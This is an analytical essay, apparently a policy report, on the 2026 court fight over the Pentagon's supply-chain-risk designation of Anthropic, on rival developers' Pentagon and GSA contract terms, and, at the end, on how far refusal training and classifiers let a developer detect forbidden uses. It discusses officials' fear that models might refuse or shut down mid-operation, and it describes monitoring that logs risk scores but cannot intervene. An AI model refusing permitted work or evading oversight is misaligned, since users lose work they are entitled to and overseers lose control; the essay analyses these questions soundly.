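On March 26, Judge Lin acted first by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. In her view, the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). The injunction restored the position before Trump's post of February 27. The Pentagon still did not have to buy anything from Anthropic and could move to other suppliers. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

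Judge Lin issued her final ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27. The easiest part to decide was Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but she refused. The Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing its contractors, so it could have enforced the order by quietly not hiring firms that ignored it.

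Lin then found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law in 2010 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and stuck to them. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly.

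The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to congressional committees, but the six identical letters he sent did not. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The government's explanation later changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but by March 24 he was describing only the risk in future updates. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

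#### Retaliation for speech

To win its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin replied that people can raise matters of great public concern while they negotiate. The Supreme Court had already recognized this for unions bargaining with state governments. Anthropic had also explained its reasons to both the Pentagon and the public.

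Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also announced the punishment on social media before it began the formal process, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

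The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin held that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for two years, and its records contained no mention of a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute.

#### No warning

Anthropic also had a claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Before the government both puts a damaging label on someone and takes away a legal right, it must normally give notice and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and ban anyone from selling them liquor. Lin also relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That label made Hesai ineligible for certain government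 contracts, and the designation had a similar effect on Anthropic.

Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. A warning would have given Anthropic a chance to correct this claim, which the government eventually stopped making.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But she held that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction, including against agencies that had carried out his order. Those agencies had described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping". The Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

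### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some sympathy for the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion during the case. In the order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk explained that the refusal left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts, despite Lin's injunction.

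On September 25, the same three D.C. Circuit judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

#### "Manipulate" without a bad motive

Katsas gave the words of FASCSA broad dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its product's design to deny some of its functions.

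Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic acts with noble intentions. But Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

#### The missing off switch

Anthropic pointed out that it has no back door or remote off switch in models it has delivered. Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

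This reply is partly right. The Pentagon can test a new version and reject it, but if it rejects every new version, it will soon be using an obsolete model. But as Lin had noticed, many suppliers pose the same risk. Most of them update their software and could slip something into an update if they wanted to. A risk that nearly every supplier poses is a weak reason to exclude one of them, unless there is some further reason to distrust that one.

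Katsas found the further reason in Claude's earlier refusals and the company's question about the overseas operation. Defense News quoted his concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. He also rejected the argument that the Pentagon should have tried a milder measure. He held that Hegseth could make a clean break without first examining all of every contractor's uses of Claude.

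#### Late notice

FASCSA required the Pentagon to warn Anthropic in advance unless urgency justified a delay. The majority held that any error in not warning Anthropic first was harmless because an earlier hearing would have ended the same way. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind.

That conclusion depends on the later hearing being a fair substitute for the earlier one. By March 19, Hegseth had told the public "This decision is final". That gave him a strong reason to reject whatever he heard next, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done with an open mind in February. Lin had dealt with the same problem under section 3252 and decided she could not presume the errors made no difference.

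On due process, the majority held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing its side. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to remove the software. The Pentagon may have had better grounds for hurrying to keep Claude out of new contracts, but that isn't an obvious emergency either.

#### Contract terms or speech?

The majority agreed that Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety were protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but it found no connection between the speech and the exclusion. Its reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, rests mainly on the timing of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a $200 million contract. In January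 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the lawful-use clause on February 26.

Lin used almost the same dates to reach the opposite conclusion. She reasoned that the bans could not explain a sudden punishment because they had been in place for two years, whereas the publicity was new. But Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism, so neither argument can establish from the timing which of the two angered the government.

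Hegseth's threat of February 24 depended on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, not on whether it kept quiet. This supports the majority, at least on why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. But a contract dispute cannot explain the wider measures against civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business, and Lin's explanation of those measures is much more convincing.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to supply something is not speech, even when the refusal is principled and comes with a statement of principle. It allows one exception, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites that went against her beliefs. A language model is built partly out of expression, so a developer might argue that an order to train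 a special version would be compelled speech by the developer. Anthropic did not make that argument in its complaint.

### Which reading fits the words of the law?

Henderson dissented on the meaning of FASCSA and did not reach the First Amendment claim. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

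The text gives the majority's reading some support. Of the acts listed, Congress applied "maliciously" only to introducing unwanted functions, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. A company might extract data just to make money, for example. Congress also could have copied the phrase "an adversary" from section 3252 when it wrote FASCSA, but it wrote "any person" instead.

But "any person" defines only who can pose the risk, not which acts count. When a list of specific acts ends with "or otherwise" and a general verb, courts usually read that verb to cover only acts of the same kind. A restriction that the supplier announced before the sale has little in common with sabotage or malicious code.

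The broad reading also means that the definition rules out very little, since every software company arranges and controls the design of its product. If an accounting program stops clerks from approving their own expenses, its maker has skilfully arranged the design to decline to allow a function, which seems to satisfy the majority's definition. Henderson made a similar point about contracts. On this reading, manipulation is a certainty rather than a risk whenever a supplier is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. No agency would call the accounting program a danger to national security, but the only real protection left is that the agency itself must find the exclusion necessary, and judges defer heavily to such findings.

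Henderson has the better argument about the statute's wording. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, says the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers.

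The majority's reasoning has another gap. The restrictions that Katsas described as manipulation were in the model's training, not in the two contractual bans that Anthropic refused to drop. If Anthropic had signed the lawful-use clause, it could still have trained the next version of Claude to refuse some requests. The government told Lin's court that it feared such changes regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected Anthropic.

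A defender of the majority could say that the refusal was a clue to what the company might train into future models. That is reasonable, since a developer willing to lose a contract over a ban might also want to train its models to refuse the banned uses. But by this reasoning, a developer looks more dangerous the more firmly it holds to its usage limits.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but it held that they did not control a case under FASCSA. FASCSA's phrase "any person may manipulate" can cover a company that section 3252's "an adversary may subvert" does not. Lin had no power to review the FASCSA exclusion.

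The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Both courts asked whether the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech, and they gave different answers about decisions Hegseth made on the same day. The burden of proof explains part of the difference. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority never reached that question because it found that Anthropic had not proved a link between its speech and the government's actions. The courts also reviewed different punishments. Lin considered the designation together with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

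In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other business.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the required notice after citing urgency in a single sentence. It also says that it received less protection than the court's earlier decisions give to alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that the majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words.

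Soon after the designation, Lawfare suggested that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed the government's case. The statements badly hurt the case in San Francisco, but Katsas gave them little weight, saying that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether the government acted lawfully.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but there is some reason to expect one here. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this one. The reversals show that the judges are willing to step in, but they are weaker evidence of the odds in any particular case because the count leaves out the rulings that the full court let stand. The conflict with Lin's decision and the sharp dissent probably help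 Anthropic more. As of mid-November, the D.C. Circuit's docket showed no decision on the request.

Lin's ruling could also be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said in August that the government was likely to appeal. The appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the Constitution.

### What a developer can count on

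No court will make the government buy a model on terms it dislikes. Lin and the D.C. Circuit agree on that, and Anthropic never asked for it. The only exception is that, since 1996, the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment gives contractors some protection when the government ends their contracts because of what they said. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not say yes or no. She thought it plainly could not. But an official who wants to drop a critical supplier can usually point to a disputed contract term, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling that may well be enough.

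The courts better protect a developer from punishment that extends beyond the government's own purchasing. The government could not name any law that allowed Hegseth to cut Anthropic off from contractors' private business, and it could not persuade Lin that a dispute with the Pentagon justified a ban across civilian agencies. These were the most expensive threats, so removing them leaves a developer with much less to lose by refusing.

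If the government excludes a developer from the whole defence supply chain, the developer's protection depends on which law the government uses. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to show something like a risk of covert sabotage by an adversary, but under FASCSA, as the D.C. Circuit now reads it, openly restricting a product can be enough. An official who wants to exclude a developer will therefore choose FASCSA, and will probably be more careful than Hegseth was about what he posts online. Every FASCSA challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit, so only the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress can change that reading.

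Contractors may also go further than the law requires in avoiding Anthropic's products. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using those products entirely. A company that uses Claude only in its private business has no legal duty to stop, but it may decide that keeping its government and private work separate is not worth the trouble.

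Court protection also comes slowly. Lin's first order took 17 days, soon enough to save much of Anthropic's civilian business. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months. By then the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude had passed and most of the classified work had moved to competitors, so even a victory would not have restored the classified work Anthropic had lost.

Anthropic won its First Amendment claim in San Francisco because it had argued in public. A developer that quietly refused the same clause to avoid a fight would have had much less speech for a court to protect and would have had to rely mostly on the procurement laws. But the government also cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason not to trust it. Henderson thought the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

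## What do the terms accepted by other developers commit the government to?

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Biddle reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". On February 28 the company published several paragraphs of the contract, and on March 2 it added two sentences it had negotiated since. These excerpts are the best public evidence of what a developer that accepts a lawful-use clause can get from the Pentagon.

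### Three red lines and the wording behind them

In its military work, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. Anthropic's dispute was over only the first two, so OpenAI appears to have asked for more.

But the contract starts with a broad permission. The Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. The sentences that follow add some restrictions, but they mostly prohibit what the law already forbids.

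The Pentagon agrees that the model will not control an autonomous weapon by itself "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a weapon, this term doesn't apply. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban fully autonomous ones. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can permit a weapon that picks its own targets after a commander decides to launch it. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, which the Pentagon had already imposed on itself.

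Similarly, OpenAI's public red line covers high-stakes automated decisions in general, while the contract covers only those for which an existing rule requires human approval. If the Pentagon decided that it could revoke security clearances without human approval, using the model to do so would cross OpenAI's red line but might not break the contract.

On surveillance, the February wording required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It also required compliance with several other authorities, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs the intelligence agencies. The contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a term that is easy to satisfy because every Pentagon intelligence programme operates under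 some constraint. The Pentagon also could not use the model for domestic law enforcement except where the law allows it. The main such law is the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the army as police.

Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. If the Pentagon spied on people illegally, OpenAI could not normally sue on their behalf, but a term prohibiting such spying would give the company its own grounds to end the contract.

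### The March amendment

After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance, under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the same wording, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal information it has bought. This appears to be a real concession, because bought data had been Amodei's main example of surveillance that the law allows.

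The ban probably covers some legal surveillance as well as illegal surveillance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue otherwise, because its first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the ban reaches only as far as those laws do. But the ban also mentions bought data, and the Pentagon regards buying such data as legal. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, that mention would have no effect, and courts try not to read contracts in a way that makes part of them useless.

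The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger problem. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the caveat about intent a "get out of jail free card". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* connects the wording to what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, in which an agency gathering data in bulk to watch foreigners also collects data on Americans. "Incidental" here means secondary, not accidental. In 2013 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that it did so routinely.

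Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But his doubt is reasonable, because the published wording does not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement, but it did not quote a clause saying so. Carson doubted that one existed, since it would keep OpenAI's models out of intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. Even a firm clause might only delay such use. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrote that she would want to work with the National Security Agency "if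 the right safeguards were in place".

### Does the contract freeze the law?

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim that later changes in the law cannot loosen its contract. It gives a date for only one rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control depends on what "Department policy requires", with no date. The surveillance statutes are cited with years, but only as part of their names. The contract also refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives without saying when they must apply, and the natural reading is on the day somebody uses the model. The permission for "all lawful purposes" would also seem to grow if Congress made something new lawful.

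OpenAI may have a separate clause that fixes the date for all the rules its contract cites. If it doesn't, its claim looks optimistic. This matters because the update of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered may require less human control. If it does, OpenAI and the Pentagon will have to work out which version of the directive binds them.

### Who decides, and what can OpenAI do about a breach?

The Pentagon first decides whether a use is allowed. It knows how it is using the model, and its lawyers advise on what is lawful. According to a CNBC report relayed by The Intercept, Altman told his staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. OpenAI can form its own view because it runs the model in its cloud and has security-cleared staff working with the users. But the published clauses do not provide for an independent party to settle disagreements.

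OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. This is a drastic remedy for anything short of a flagrant breach, and it has become riskier since February. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure suppliers cannot cut off systems the military depends on, and the D.C. Circuit has since upheld the exclusion of a company for restricting its product. Termination would also do little for people the Pentagon had already spied on.

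It isn't clear how freely OpenAI could leave its agreement with the Pentagon. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending. But the Pentagon's large AI deals are "other transaction agreements", which, as the journalist Jack Poulson explains, fall outside the main federal procurement regulation. The two sides can largely write their own rules for disputes, and OpenAI has not published the rules it agreed to.

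### The unpublished contract

Other transaction agreements are also exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear matters up. He thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were hollow, or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. A more charitable possibility is that the unpublished parts are stronger than the published ones.

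Mulligan told one critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". She also claimed the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale, although it had done this for years. That mistake somewhat supports Rozenshtein's second suggestion.

The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained some of the paperwork for OpenAI's agreement with the government through a public records lawsuit. Biddle found that the February 27 version has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. So OpenAI negotiated something about oversight, but outsiders cannot tell how much it commits the government to.

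A dispute over another document shows how hard it is to check even a simple claim. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a version of the contract under which OpenAI would supply models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told the reporter to disregard that confirmation. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and OpenAI had rejected it. The Pentagon said the phrase was in none of its active contracts with the company. OpenAI and the Pentagon may well be right, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But the corresponding passage in the February 27 version is blacked out too, and the government gave no date for releasing the correct document.

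Evans also told Biddle that all three red lines are in the signed agreement. If they appear there without qualification, the contract is considerably stronger than the excerpts, which limit weapons and automated decisions only where another rule requires human involvement. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing about a page of text.

### An example: buying people's locations

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of location records from a data broker, which collected them from phone apps. The file covers two million phones in an American city. The office asks a model to work out where each owner sleeps, works and worships, and to flag anyone who moves around like a foreign agent.

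The law leaves the government a lot of room to buy personal data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over long-term location records. It did not decide whether the government may buy similar records from a willing seller. FISA mainly regulates wiretaps and other interception, so a purchase generally falls outside it. Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect publicly available information under rules approved by the attorney general, and the Pentagon counts information the public can buy as publicly available. Those rules restrict what an agency may do with information about Americans, but they do not generally require a warrant to search bought data.

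The office would also have a precedent. In 2021 The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' GPS locations and used them without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden, whose staff had investigated, that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

Under a bare lawful-use clause, the project can go ahead once the office's lawyers agree. OpenAI's February wording would probably allow it too, because the monitoring is not "unconstrained" if the office has a foreign intelligence purpose and follows some procedures. On an ordinary reading, the March wording forbids it because the office is deliberately tracking Americans with data it bought. Anthropic's refused limit would also forbid it, since profiling two million people is mass surveillance whatever the lawyers conclude.

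Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* draws the contrast between the companies more sharply. In its account, Anthropic wanted to ban these uses even when they were legal, while OpenAI's contract would permit any that were. This fits the February wording well, but the March amendment narrows the gap. The results also depend on the details of the request:

| What the office asks for | Lawful-use clause alone | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March | Anthropic's refused limit |
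|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of everyone in the city | Allowed if lawyers approve | Probably allowed | Forbidden on an ordinary reading | Forbidden |
| A profile of one American | Allowed if lawyers approve | Probably allowed | Forbidden on an ordinary reading | Probably allowed |
| Profiles of foreigners, from a file that also covers Americans | Allowed if lawyers approve | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |

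OpenAI's March wording is stricter than Anthropic's limit when the target is a single American, because OpenAI's ban on surveillance does not include the word "mass". The last row is the most worrying, because an office that wanted to keep its project could say that it was looking for foreigners and that the Americans in the file were incidental.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. AI Today's *DOD expands classified AI work with eight companies, excluding Anthropic* lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle and the start-up Reflection AI. The deals moved the companies' models from pilot projects into everyday use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI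 Firms* (2026).

Much less is public about these terms than about OpenAI's. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported in April that Google would let the military use its Gemini model for lawful purposes in classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Sina's Chinese version of the report, *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), added that the details had not been published.

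If that is accurate, Google got both of the exclusions that Anthropic wanted, at least on paper. How much they restrict the government depends on whether they apply regardless of the law, as Anthropic's would have, or only where existing rules apply, like OpenAI's limit on weapons. The second, weaker kind seems more likely. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract by July, and it would be odd for him to grant Google what he had just punished Anthropic for requesting.

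xAI's terms are more obscure still. Biddle found no oversight section in the documents released about Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over their classified-network agreements, so this is weak evidence. Hegseth told Amodei in February that his other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that xAI had not put up much resistance.

All four developers, including Anthropic, signed contracts in 2025 that included "autonomous systems" among the areas in which they would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase is broad enough to cover a drone that delivers supplies, so it is compatible with a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. But the companies did agree to work fairly close to what such a ban would prohibit.

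Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a director had left Google over its Pentagon contracts. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reported that two researchers had left the company's main AI laboratory, and cited a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. Resigning is one of the few ways to penalize a developer without seeing its contract, but these resignations were not enough to make Google withdraw.

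### The standard clause for civilian agencies

An immigration or tax agency that wanted to profile people would use a different contract from the Pentagon's. Many civilian agencies buy through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA). These contracts typically include the supplier's ordinary commercial licence, as far as federal law allows, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer's usage limits can therefore become part of the contract without anyone negotiating them.

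On March 6, the day after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, GSA proposed a contract clause numbered 552.239-7001. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A system could not refuse a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

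GSA's draft rule would not have required suppliers to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. It targeted what suppliers add around the model, such as filters and restrictions on use. The law firm Baker Botts wrote that GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor. The firm also noticed a conflict within the draft, which required truthful answers. Developers make models refuse some questions because the answers would be unreliable, so removing those refusals could make the model less truthful.

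The clause would have affected many companies besides the developers. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the developer of the model in its tool, even if their only agreement was a standard online form. Companies already on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or leave. The draft let an agency and a supplier agree on different licence terms for a particular order, but the supplier would have had to persuade the agency each time.

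After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a much milder version on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that GSA had removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work defined in the contract or order, and only the model's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

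This gives usage limits a much better chance of surviving, but the agency still has a large say in defining the work, and an order for "data analysis" could cover almost anything. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* advised AI providers concerned about how the government will use their systems to pay attention to how broadly each order is written.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes since June, but none to the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It still overrides conflicting supplier terms, according to a later Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*,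 and GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts from November 6.

The government also gave itself more freedom to stop using a model. Under the June draft, it could suspend use until the supplier fixed a performance problem, but now it can suspend use at any time. It can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials might label some content ideological as a reason not to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause left officials a little room to coerce a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

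Any customer should be able to stop using a product it dislikes. But a developer that wants to keep its government business now has to consider whether an official might see a refusal as ideological.

### How competition weakens a limit

If one developer forbids a use and another allows it, the government can buy from the second. So the loosest terms among the adequate suppliers determine what the government can do. Suppose each supplier has an 80 percent chance of keeping a particular ban under pressure, independently of the others. With four suppliers, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With eight, it is about 17 percent.

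Real suppliers aren't independent, which probably makes things worse. The first developer to refuse may prevent something, but once a rival has agreed, a developer that refuses loses the contract and prevents very little. It therefore has a weaker moral reason to hold out and a financial reason to give in.

The business at stake is growing quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon portal that Anthropic was negotiating to join when the dispute began, went from 80,000 users at its December launch to 1.5 million daily users in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). At that point it ran on Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two competitors on August 31. With three suppliers in one portal, the Pentagon can do without any one of them.

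Developers had been loosening their limits before this dispute. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. Competition may explain these changes, since it is hard to keep turning down customers this large while rivals sign them up. Both companies may also have changed their minds about working with the military.

A developer with a clearly better model can more easily insist on its terms. The National Security Agency's interest in Mythos suggests that the government will tolerate a supplier it has blacklisted if the product is good enough. But such leads tend to be short, as Anthropic's lead on the classified networks was.

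By signing when it did, OpenAI showed that the Pentagon could get a leading model without accepting Anthropic's bans. OpenAI tried to limit the damage by asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI laboratory, which would stop suppliers from undercutting one another. It also said it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and Anthropic, and asked the government to try to resolve it.

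Suppliers did better against GSA than against the Pentagon. They could all read the same draft and object at the same time, and none of them could win business by quietly accepting it first. GSA also had to worry that the best suppliers would leave, which, as Baker Botts pointed out, would have forced agencies to buy from smaller and less capable vendors. The draft's rules on foreign components and data ownership gave even companies with no usage limits a reason to complain. At the Pentagon, each developer negotiates alone and mostly in secret, so it may not know what its rivals have already conceded.

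## Can a developer detect or stop a forbidden use?

A contractual ban on surveillance does little if the developer never finds out about violations. OpenAI says it would find out, because it runs the model and the software around it. Anthropic told two courts that it would not, because it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude. Even a developer with full access to the traffic would have trouble detecting forbidden uses, because they often look exactly like permitted ones.

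### What each tool can do

Refusal training is the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. A model will tend to decline the same requests in a secret data centre as on a public website, even when nobody from the company is watching. But a refusal doesn't alert the developer, and the developer has to decide in advance what the model should refuse. Government versions often refuse less. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that ordinary versions of Claude may decline to work with classified material, so the company trained Claude Gov to handle it.

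Classifiers score how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. They can block a request or just record it, and a developer can usually update them much faster than it can retrain a model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguards are much more limited. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

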